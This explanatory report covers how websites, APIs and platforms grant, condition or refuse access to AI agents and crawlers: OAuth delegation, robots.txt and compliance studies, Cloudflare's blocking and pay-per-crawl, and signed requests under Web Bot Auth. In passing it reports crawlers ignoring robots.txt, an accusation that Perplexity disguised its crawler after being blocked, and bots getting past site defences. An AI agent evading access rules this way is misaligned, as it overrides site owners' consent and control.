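# Access to APIs, networks, platforms and data as a condition on what AI agents can do

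## How AI agents reach online services, and who can refuse them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as fetching pages, sending messages or placing orders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser to compare products and buy goods. Nearly everything such an agent does online happens on other people's equipment and under their rules. In this report, a "service" is any website, app, network, operating system or data interface that an agent seeks to use. A service such as a bank's website or a phone network can admit the agent, refuse it, or admit it on an access condition, which is anything the service requires first, such as identification, the user's consent or a fee.

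Developers can shape an AI agent's behaviour through training, but an online service can also limit the harm an agent does there by refusing it access, regardless of how well the training worked. Companies can use the same power to keep out a competitor's agent or charge it for entry, so courts and competition authorities are now involved.

### One errand, seven services

Suppose a user in London asks an agent on her phone to find a train to Manchester on Friday evening, tell Sam when it arrives, and pay for the ticket. The agent depends on the following.

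| What the agent needs | What for | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Interpreting the request and choosing each step | The model's developer, often a different company from the agent's developer |
| Phone operating system | Running in the background, reading the screen, opening other apps | Apple or Google on most phones, sometimes the phone's maker |
| Network | Carrying the agent's requests, and any telephone call | The mobile or broadband company, and the security companies that filter traffic for websites |
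| Website or data interface | Times, fares and seats | The train operator, the ticket seller or the body that runs the data feed |
| Account | The user's railcard, saved details and orders | The ticket seller |
| Messaging channel | The message to Sam | The company behind the messaging app, or the carrier for a text message |
| Bank data and payment | Checking the balance and paying | The user's bank and the card company |

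Some of these refusals matter more than others. The agent can do nothing without the model, but if it only lacks the messaging channel, it can still buy the ticket, and the user has to write to Sam herself.

The train search alone depends on several separate decisions about access. According to the Rail Delivery Group's *Access to our data feeds*, anyone in Great Britain has been free since June 2014 to use Darwin, the engine that supplies live departure times, platform numbers and delays. The Online Journey Planner, which works out routes, fares and ticket availability, requires a formal licence. Without that licence, a developer's agent can use Darwin to tell a user that her train is late, but cannot use the planner to look up the fare. Darwin's historical performance data is free of charge, but users must first sign up to the Rail Data Marketplace, according to the UK government's page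 *Real-time and historic train information*.

Some rail companies have opened their services to one particular assistant, ChatGPT, but kept part of the transaction for themselves. The French ticket seller SNCF Connect launched an app inside ChatGPT in April 2026, with a journey search for one passenger travelling one way (SNCF Connect, 2026). Eurostar's app lets travellers look up trains and fares inside ChatGPT, then sends them to eurostar.com to book and pay, according to Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead as it becomes first rail operator*.

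### The API route and the page route

An API, or application programming interface, is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. If no API exists, or an agent doesn't have permission to use it, the agent can still try to use the pages made for people by reading the screen, typing and clicking.

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that use a service through its API with agents that use its graphical user interface (GUI), the pages and buttons. Its example is a request to add a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar at 4 pm on 8 March. With the right credentials, an API agent creates the event in a single call. A GUI agent opens the calendar in a browser, finds the date, fills in the fields and clicks to save, and a redesign or a pop-up window can disrupt it at any step.

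The API route also did better in early tests. On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, *Beyond Browsing* (2024) reported that agents using APIs completed 29.2% of tasks, about 15 points more than agents that only browsed, while agents free to use both routes completed 38.9%. Models have improved so much since then that these percentages are out of date, but there is still reason to mix the routes because many sites have no API or only a partial one. Zhang and colleagues observe that an API agent can use only the functions a developer has chosen to expose, and that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their systems. A page agent can in principle operate anything visible on the screen.

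For the service, the API route is far easier to control. Each request normally arrives with a key or token that the service issued, so the service can count requests per key and slow down one client or cancel its key without affecting the others. Under its *Fair Usage Policy*, Ireland's National Transport Authority gives each user of its live data a pair of personal, non-transferable tokens and attributes all activity on them to that user. Each token allows one call every 60 seconds, or at most 1,440 a day, and the authority may change the limit at its discretion. A developer whose agent serves thousands of passengers through one token would have to fetch the data once a minute and answer every passenger from that copy.

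A service can also set different limits for different types of requests and users. According to Entur's *Rate Limiting*, Norway's journey planner counts trip searches separately from other requests because they use the most resources. It applies a default quota to the public and a custom one to partners with an agreement.

Agents that use a service's web pages are much harder for the service to identify and refuse. Such an agent may run in the user's own browser, on the user's home connection and login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes this kind of agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's. The service has to guess from indirect signs, such as click speed or network address. If it mistakes a person for an agent, it shuts out a human customer, and even when it is right,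 suspending the account shuts out the customer along with the agent. Some page agents are easier to spot because they run from their developer's servers or announce their name, but a service cannot count on either.

A developer can also combine these routes by wrapping a series of clicks in an API-like interface. Another program can then call one function to generate an accounting report, for example, while software underneath works through the menus. If an outsider builds the wrapper, the service still receives only page traffic and doesn't gain the control its own API would provide.

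### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. In delegation, a user gives an agent some of her own permissions. When the user in the errand logs in to the ticket seller, the seller authenticates her, and its authorization rules let her see only her own orders. She might then delegate to the agent permission to buy one ticket, but not to change her address or delete her account. South points out that the seller now must authenticate both the agent's software and the user, and also needs a record of what the user meant to allow.

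The crude way for a user to delegate access is to give a third party her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The third party has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit how long that access lasts. To cut off one third party, she has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects.

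OAuth, the common method by which a user grants an app limited access without sharing a password, replaces the password with a token made for the purpose. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site; she logs in only with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token of its own. Applied to the train errand, the steps are these:

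1. The agent (in OAuth's terms, the client) asks the user for authorization, preferably by sending her to the ticket seller's login page.
2. She logs in there and approves the permissions, and the agent receives a grant, which is evidence of her approval.
3. The agent presents the grant to the seller's authorization server and proves its own identity.
4. The server checks both and issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime.
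5. The agent sends the token with its request to the resource server, which holds her account.
6. The resource server checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

When the token expires the agent may use a second credential, a refresh token, to get another with the same permissions or fewer.

The ticket seller runs the servers in this exchange or chooses who does, so OAuth records the user's consent but doesn't oblige the seller to act on it. The seller can refuse to accept the agent as a client, offer only narrow permissions, or cancel a token the user wants to keep.

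Newer tools for agents also use OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as the primary method of authorization in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. South recounts that the protocol's first design had no authentication, and that its later method of open registration let any client obtain credentials without a link to a real developer or company. A service can cancel such a credential, but it does not learn whom it has refused, and open registration does not stop the same party from signing up again.

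Another weakness is that agents using web pages or a borrowed login usually impersonate the user, so the service's log shows her name and does not record that an agent acted. South recommends tokens that name both the user who granted the authority and the agent that exercises it. Common practice falls short of this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite earlier figures showing that 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. They judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but a chain of steps badly: if the user's agent passes the ticket purchase to a second agent, no deployed standard lets the seller verify the permission back to her.

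Most of the settled practice comes from inside companies, where one employer controls the agent, the accounts and the data. Booth and colleagues limit their proposed project to that setting and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The ticket seller would see the user's agent as one of these external agents. NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

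### Means of refusal and conditions of entry

A service can refuse an agent through technical blocking, contract terms or the law. Technical blocking includes cancelling a key, rejecting requests from certain network addresses, showing a puzzle meant for humans, and, on a phone, withholding permission to read the screen. It takes effect immediately and doesn't require a court, but when used on web pages it also blocks visitors the service didn't intend to block.

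Contract terms cover conduct that a filter would miss. The Irish transport authority prohibits automated scripts that place excessive demand on its data service, and anything else it considers inappropriate "at its sole discretion". A breach gives the authority grounds to close an account or bring a claim. The terms do not by themselves stop requests from arriving, and neither does robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator states which automated visitors should stay out.

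Law adds the threat of penalties or a court order, for instance under anti-hacking statutes that prohibit unauthorized access. It can also help an agent gain access, when a statute or regulator requires a service to provide it.

Short of refusal, a service can set conditions:

- Identification: the agent, its developer or its user has to say who they are. Chan and colleagues compare this with a number plate, which ties a car to a person, and note that the name need not be public.
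- Consent: the user has to approve the access, as in OAuth. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records, one for the user's general instruction and one for the particular basket. South warns that people who face thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex.
- Payment: the developer or user pays per request, by subscription or for a licence. KYAPay, another protocol that South describes, puts identity and payment details into one token so that an agent can sign up and pay at a service where its user has no account.
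- Rate limits: the service caps the number of requests in a period, as in Ireland and Norway.
- Certification: someone vouches for the agent's properties, such as which data it collects or how much it may do without supervision.

### Crawlers and user-directed agents

Many of the existing defences predate agents and were aimed at crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for an index, an archive or a training set. A user-directed agent visits a service because a particular user asked it to do something there. On the train errand, it might open a dozen pages on the ticket seller's site, some of them inside the user's account. A crawler would copy every public timetable page it could find and return later for the changes, without a user waiting for any particular page.

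A single request from an agent can look the same as one from a scraper. South expects that websites which tighten their defences against scraping will block well-behaved agents too. The distinction can also be unclear on the developer's side, because a company that fetches a page for a user could keep a copy for training.

### Why services refuse, and why users and developers want access

The most obvious reason for a service to refuse agents is the load they put on it. Entur says its quotas are meant to keep the service stable and ensure fair use among all consumers, and Ireland's National Transport Authority warns that scripts and scraping can degrade the service for others. Its policy also requires users to comply with fraud law and forbids uses that infringe privacy. Fraud and privacy become greater concerns once an agent enters a user's account, because a ticket seller may be unable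 to tell an agent with permission from a thief with a stolen password, and the user's messages include other people's words. Zhang and colleagues raise the related risk of mistakes, noting that a page agent may stumble into privileged or destructive functions that nobody meant it to use.

Services also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. A site funded by advertising loses revenue when an agent retrieves a fare without anyone seeing the ads. A ticket seller loses the chance to suggest a hotel as well. A company with its own assistant also has a reason to keep rival agents away from its customers, though competitors tend to mention this reason more readily than the company does.

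Users can reply that they already have permission to do every step by hand, and that the agent only saves them effort. The agent matters more to someone who cannot easily use a screen, and Zhang and colleagues list accessibility among the uses of page agents. Agent developers add that where a service publishes no API, an agent can use it only through its web pages. Developers would also benefit from common rules for access. If each service approves its own short list of assistants, as the rail companies have begun to do with ChatGPT, a new developer has to negotiate with every service. South foresees a similar burden if each vendor builds its own identity system for agents and developers must connect to them one by one.

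## Websites: crawling rules, blocking by default and payment per page

A website can ask crawlers and user-directed agents to follow published rules, block them, or charge them for each page. The US company Cloudflare has a large influence on all three because it filters traffic for about a fifth of the web. Automated requests overtook human ones on Cloudflare's network in May 2026, according to *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026).

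### The robots.txt file

Martijn Koster, who ran a website, came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, as Google's Gary Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines followed it by custom for decades. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal version as RFC 9309. The file is plain text and always sits at the same address on a site. A ticket seller's file might look like this:

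```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help/
```

GPTBot is the crawler with which OpenAI collects training data, and the asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. The standard, Koster (2022), *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, sets out how a crawler should read such a file:

1. The crawler downloads the file from the top level of the site.
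2. It looks for its own name and follows the rules listed there. GPTBot may fetch nothing from this site except robots.txt itself.
3. A crawler that does not find its name follows the rules under the asterisk. If the file has no asterisk group either, no rules apply.
4. The crawler compares the address of each page it wants with the rules, and the longest match wins. A crawler under the asterisk may therefore read a page in /account/help/, even though the rest of /account/ is closed. It may also fetch any page that no rule matches.

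If a server error keeps the crawler from reading the file, it must treat the whole site as closed.

Crawling rules depend on crawlers following them voluntarily. A web server sends a page to any visitor that requests it unless the owner has set up a separate block, and each crawler chooses the name it gives. Koster states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises owners to protect private pages by other means, since listing private addresses in a public file shows people where to look. Some legal scholars argue that ignoring the file can still have legal consequences, according to the literature review in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

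The standard also covers only which pages a crawler may fetch. It has no field for a price or for how the crawler's operator may use the copy. A site owner who wants pages to appear in search results but not in training data can specify this only if the operator uses a different name for each purpose.

### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how fast websites adopted robots.txt rules restricting AI. They tracked the rules at about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In April 2023 such restrictions were almost nonexistent. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains, according to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal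 for a new licensing file.

More recent figures depend heavily on which sites the researchers count. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Cloudflare reported in September 2026 that 17% of sites across its whole network restricted AI training and fewer than 1% blocked search crawlers. Site owners also disagree about individual crawlers. According to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt*, more sites explicitly refuse GPTBot than any other AI crawler, and more sites explicitly allow it than any other.

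### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obey robots.txt files at Duke University. They logged about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025, and found 130 bots that gave a recognizable name. On one busy site, they replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter one. The first file allowed nearly everything, the second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third allowed them into only one section of the site, and the fourth barred them from the whole site. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the two strictest files.

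For the 30-second rule, the researchers calculated the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other rules, they calculated the share of requests that robots.txt allowed. A score of 100% on the closed site means the bot requested only robots.txt.

| Bot | Purpose | 30-second wait | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training data | 63% | 31% | 100% |
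| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Fetching pages for a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training data | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Search and Siri | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training data | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average across categories of bot | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

On average, bots complied less as the rules became stricter, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots complied fully when the rules closed the whole site. ChatGPT-User, the closest of these to a user-directed agent, mostly ignored the rule that left one section open but fully obeyed the one that closed everything. Kim and colleagues do not explain this odd pattern.

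The scores are rough because they come from one site, and many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to. Bots also name themselves, so an impostor's requests count against the bot it imitates. Kim and colleagues also found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, so an owner who adds a rule may wait days for it to take effect.

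Two other studies found better behaviour among the large companies. Kim and colleagues describe a small study in which six of seven AI bots respected robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored it. The other study, cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, concluded that major AI crawlers generally respect the file.

Websites are having less success at blocking bots in 2026, although much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, reported that bots are "shockingly effective" at getting past defences, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*. The magazine publisher People Inc said in the same TollBit report that it blocks tens of thousands of unwanted bots a day and still misses some.

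### Blocking by default

A website blocks a visitor when its server, or a company that handles its traffic, refuses to send the page. Cloudflare can do this for its customers because requests pass through its network before they reach the site. According to a Cloudflare press release (2025), the company introduced a one-click option to block AI crawlers in September 2024, and more than a million customers had chosen it by July 2025. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains that crawlers were still let in unless the site's owner chose to block them.

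On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owner of every new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow AI crawlers. Most site owners had never faced this choice. The company advertised the change as blocking "by default", although in practice new customers had to decide for themselves.

A year later Cloudflare split that choice into three. The new categories, as Cloudflare (2026) defines them, are:

- Search: crawlers that index pages in order to answer questions about them later.
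- Training: crawlers that collect content to train or fine-tune a model.
- Agent: automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf", including chatbots that fetch a page and agents that operate a browser.

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has recommended different settings for sites with and without ads. On a new site with ads, the preset allows search crawlers, blocks crawlers that collect training data, and blocks agents from the pages with ads. On other new sites it allows all three, according to Cloudflare. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reports that the defaults also apply to existing customers on the free plan who had not chosen their own settings.

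The 2026 defaults matter more for user-directed agents than the 2025 ones did. If a user asks her agent to compare rail fares on a new travel site that carries ads, Cloudflare will block the agent unless the site's owner has changed the setting, although she can open the same page herself. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reports that there is "no opt-out directive" for agents yet, only a block, so the owner has no milder option, such as publishing a request that agents keep to certain pages.

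Google was harder for websites to block because it uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both search and AI. Neil Vogel, the head of People Inc, said his company blocked almost all AI crawlers except OpenAI's, because the two companies have a deal, and Google's, because it needed the traffic from Google search. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that, from September, sites refusing AI training would also block crawlers used for both search and AI. It dropped the plan on the day it was due to take effect.

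Instead, sites that had blocked training moved to a new setting, Disallow AI Training. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* describes how it works. Cloudflare writes a no-training preference into the site's robots.txt and keeps admitting mixed crawlers if it has labelled their operators "Accountable". To earn the label, an operator must meet four conditions or commit to a date for meeting them:

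- Sites can opt out of AI training.
- Sites can opt out of AI summaries.
- Sites can see which of their pages the operator made available for training.
- Opting out of training does not affect a site's place in ordinary search results.

Apple, Google and Microsoft all received the label, partly because of promises they made. Microsoft's Bing does not plan to honour the robots.txt preference until early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. Cloudflare is therefore making a request to three of the largest crawler operators instead of blocking them as planned. A site can still block Googlebot completely, but it then disappears from Google's search.

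### Payment per page

Cloudflare launched pay per crawl in a private test on the same day as its 2025 default. The system uses HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", one of the standard codes with which a web server answers a request. Codes 200 (the page follows) and 403 (access forbidden) are common, but almost nobody had used 402. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) lets an owner set one price per request for a whole domain, then choose whether each crawler enters free, pays or stays out. The exchange works like this:

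1. The crawler requests a page, with a cryptographic signature that shows whose crawler it is.
2. If the owner charges that crawler, Cloudflare withholds the page and replies with code 402 and a price, such as `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
3. The crawler gives up, or repeats the request with `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01` to accept.
4. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200 and the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`.
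5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

A crawler can save a step by including the most it will pay in its first request, as `crawler-max-price`. If the site's price is lower, the crawler pays only that price. If the site's price is higher, Cloudflare returns a 402. A charge effectively blocks any crawler whose operator has no billing account with Cloudflare, because that crawler cannot pay.

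In August 2025 Cloudflare also let site owners customize the 402 reply to state their licensing terms, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication*. In December it gave verified crawlers a list of the domains that charge, so crawlers no longer had to find those domains by trial requests. Cloudflare (2025) describes this list and a rule that crawlers must sign their price offers to prevent tampering.

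Suppose that an agent reads 20 pages to answer one question about sleeper trains, at these invented prices:

| Pages | Price per page | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Free | $0.000 |
| 8 | $0.002 | $0.016 |
| 2 | $0.05 | $0.100 |
| Total: 20 | | $0.116 |

One answer costs less than 12 cents, but a developer whose agent answers a million such questions a day would owe $116,000 a day. If the developer sets a maximum of one cent per page, the daily bill falls to $16,000, but the agent can't read the two expensive pages. Its answers may then be worse, particularly if those pages are the ones with original reporting. Charging per request also costs agents more than it costs crawlers that build an index, because a crawler can pay once and use its copy for many answers, while an agent that fetches the page again for each answer pays every time.

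Cloudflare described an agent with its own budget as a future use of pay per crawl, and has since built a separate product for that purpose, the Monetization Gateway. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) says site owners can use it to charge for a web page, a dataset, an API or a tool. It says buyers pay through an open payment protocol called x402, using stablecoins, which are digital currencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. The gateway entered a closed, US-only test at the end of September 2026, with prices from $0.001 to $100 a request, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

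Adoption has been slow. Press Gazette reported that pay per crawl was still in a closed test in August 2026, more than a year after its launch. Cloudflare has since moved to "pay per use", in which AI companies pay when a publisher's content contributes to an answer. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Press Gazette that the company started with crawls because they were easiest to measure, but that use is a better sign of quality. Use is also harder to check. Southern notes that publishers are paid for the uses that buyers report, so they depend on the buyers' honesty. AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare* describes a market in which AI companies make offers and publishers accept or decline them.

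According to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026), Cloudflare had its first revenue from these products by November 2026 but gave no figure. Part of the business is selling hints about which pages have changed, rather than charging for content. OpenAI pays for these hints so that its crawler can skip unchanged pages. Stephanie Cohen had said that more than half of AI crawler visits were to pages that had not changed since the crawler last read them.

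So far publishers have benefited more clearly from separate licensing deals, in which blocking gives them leverage. Vogel told investors that AI companies were "really coming to the table" because People Inc could block them. Neither he nor Cloudflare has shown how much of the new income resulted from blocking.

### Fetches made for one user

Companies disagree about whether an agent that opens a page for one user should follow rules written for crawlers. Koster's standard does not settle the question. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which would include an agent, but its example is a search engine that follows links to build an index, which an agent does not do.

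According to Google's documentation, programs that fetch a page at a user's request can generally ignore robots.txt, because a person asked for the page. OpenAI has moved towards that position. In early 2025 it still promised that ChatGPT-User would respect the file, as Kim and colleagues recorded. In December 2025 it revised its documentation to warn that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because users start its visits.

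The dispute became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of concealing its crawler's identity after sites blocked it. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawlers with assistants and attributed another company's traffic to Perplexity. It argued that an assistant visits a page only when it needs the page to answer a user's question, and does not store the page for training. On this view, blocking the assistant interferes with the user's choice of how to read the web.

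Cloudflare puts agents in a separate category from crawlers but lets site owners decide whether to allow them. Publishers and platforms want that control. When Cloudflare introduced blocking by default in 2025, Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, said that any platform "should have a say in who is taking their content for what".

The comparison with a person's browser is more convincing for some of the publishers' concerns than for others. If the agent's developer keeps no copy, the fetch adds nothing to a training set. One fetch also puts little load on a server, although an agent can visit far more sites than a person would. Southern reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gives the example of an agent that reads 1,000 restaurant sites. The comparison is weakest for lost advertising revenue, though Perplexity's defenders can answer that people with ad blockers don't see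 the ads either, and most sites still let them in.

Publishers already have reason to worry about lost traffic. *terms.txt* summarizes a Pew Research Center study that tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when there was no summary. When a summary appeared, they clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

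### A common language for preferences and licences

Site owners who want to refuse AI training currently need a different method for each company. Google and Apple provide names that owners can block in robots.txt, Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. Bing uses a tag in the page, which also removes the page's links from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Search Engine Journal.

An IETF working group called AI Preferences has been developing a shared way for sites to state which uses of their content they allow since January 2025. One draft defines categories of use, such as AI training and search. Another lets a site attach a yes or no to each category, either in robots.txt or in the information that accompanies a page. For example, a site could refuse training with the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. The group planned to finish in August 2025 but missed that date because its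 members could not agree on the categories. Even a finished standard would only let sites state a preference, which crawlers could ignore as easily as they can ignore robots.txt today.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site set terms and prices for crawlers by adding a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence. The licence can allow free use, require credit, or set a fee per crawl or per AI answer. A group of publishers and technology companies, including Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc, backed the project when it began in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. An associated collective offers to negotiate for many sites at once, much as music societies do for songwriters. No major AI developer had agreed to pay under RSL when it launched. A site can combine the licence with a network block to keep out crawlers that refuse the terms, but RSL alone cannot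 make them pay.

### Researchers, archives and small developers

Critics object that default blocking and payment shut out people they were never meant to stop. Kim and colleagues cite an early version of this concern from Longpre and colleagues, who argued that tighter restrictions could lower the quality of open training collections. A large developer can buy a licence for the same material, but a university group or a small agent developer often cannot, and an archive has no income to pay for millions of pages.

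Exempting archives from blocking is also difficult, because AI developers use their copies. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies researchers and companies, so a publisher that allows Common Crawl's crawler may be giving free training data to companies whose own crawlers it has blocked.

Cloudflare replies that the owner decides. Pay per crawl lets an owner charge one crawler and admit another for free, and Cloudflare's preset for sites without ads leaves them open to everyone. A posted price could even help small developers, since they would not need a lawyer or a contact at each publisher. Allen, Kini and Whiteside make a similar case for small publishers in *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*. They write that a regional news site may struggle to get an AI company's attention and must then choose between blocking its crawler and letting it read everything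 in return for a few visits.

This reply is only partly convincing. An exemption helps a researcher only if thousands of owners know about the project and bother to grant one, and most people leave default settings alone. Posted prices cannot help small developers much while the payment systems remain in closed tests. Meanwhile, publishers such as People Inc admit companies they have deals with and block almost everyone else, which favours large developers.

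Cloudflare's categories also limit the preferences owners can express about crawlers. A site owner writing in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* allows the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity because their assistants show his pages to readers, and blocks those of ByteDance and Meta because he gets nothing from them. Cloudflare's tool for writing robots.txt cannot make these distinctions because it applies one rule to all training crawlers. Owners can turn the tool off and write the file themselves, for example to admit a university's crawler, but only if they know the setting exists.

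## Signed requests: how a website can tell one agent from another

A website can apply different rules to different agents only if it can tell which agent sent a request. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, is developing a way for agents and crawlers to sign their requests cryptographically. A signature lets a site recognize an agent it has dealt with before, but doesn't show whether the agent will behave well. Some IETF engineers also fear that sites would use signatures to shut out bots that serve the public.

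### Older ways to identify a bot

The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group lists three existing methods and describes all of them as insecure and hard to manage at scale. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the group's draft protocol, explains what is wrong with each.

- User-agent text is a line in every web request where the browser or bot gives its name, such as `MyCompanyBot/1.0`. Anyone can type in another bot's name. An agent that drives a Chromium browser also has a reason to send Chromium's usual text, so that pages display properly, and then the site doesn't see the agent's own name.
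- A list of IP addresses shows which network addresses a developer's bot uses. Most developers rent servers from a cloud company that owns the addresses, so little ties an address to the developer. Buying a block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.
- A shared key is a secret that the developer agrees with a site and the bot sends with each request. This works for a few partners, but an agent may need to visit any site on the web. Each extra site that holds the secret could leak it, and the developer has to contact all of them to change it.

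The charter covers search and training crawlers, archivers, link checkers, and AI agents that visit sites for a user. It applies only to sites meant mainly for people, so it leaves out APIs. The group will not work on identifying users, rating bots' reputations or detecting bots that choose not to sign. Signatures therefore cannot help a ticket seller spot an agent that uses a person's own browser and appears to be that person.

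### How a signed request works

A public-key signature uses a pair of linked keys. The owner computes a signature for a particular message with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and any change to the signed text makes the check fail.

Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, an existing IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. Suppose a developer runs a rail-booking agent from the invented domain railhelper.example. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the process is as follows:

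1. The developer creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. The developer publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its domain: `https://railhelper.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs chosen parts of the request and adds three headers, which are lines of information sent along with it.
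4. The ticket seller's server reads the domain in the Signature-Agent header, fetches the directory from it and finds the right key. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
5. The server checks the signature with that key and confirms that it has not expired.
6. The server applies whatever rule the site's owner has set for railhelper.example, such as admitting its requests, slowing them down or refusing them.

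A company that filters the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can carry out the last three steps for the owner. A signed request might look like this, with invented values and extra line breaks to make it readable:

```
GET /trains/london-manchester HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://railhelper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                      "signature-agent";key="sig");
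                 created=1791374400;
                 expires=1791374700;
                 keyid="NFcW...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:kT9v...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` lines | The page the agent wants and the site it is on |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the developer publishes its public key |
| List in brackets | What the signature covers: the method (GET), the site, the page and the Signature-Agent entry |
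| `created` and `expires` | Noon UTC on 7 October 2026 and five minutes later, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, which tells the server which key to use |
| `tag` | A label for signatures that follow this protocol |
| `Signature` | The signature itself, shortened here |

The draft says the signature must cover the site and the Signature-Agent entry, but developers can leave out everything else. If they do, anyone who captures the request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. They also advise developers to sign the method and the page, as in the example, so that someone who captures the request can only repeat it.

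These parts don't cover the body of a request, which holds the details an agent submits in a form. To protect a ticket order, the developer would also have to sign a digest, a short code calculated from the body. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and requiring a digest would stop agents from sending large files piece by piece.

A server may also be unable to check a signature because the developer's directory is offline. Meunier and Major want sites to treat such a request as "unverified" rather than invalid, and to judge it by their usual methods. One outage could leave many sites unable to verify that developer's requests.

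Stolen keys are a more serious weakness. The developer can delete a stolen key from the directory but can't alert the sites that hold a copy. Those sites keep accepting the key until they fetch the directory again. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a private key matching a public key at railhelper.example signed those parts of the request. If the ticket seller had no trouble with railhelper.example last month, it can now tell that the same party is back. The signature leaves several other things open:

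- Who runs the agent: a domain name does not say who is behind it or whether they are honest. Anyone can register a name that looks like a known company's and sign requests from it correctly.
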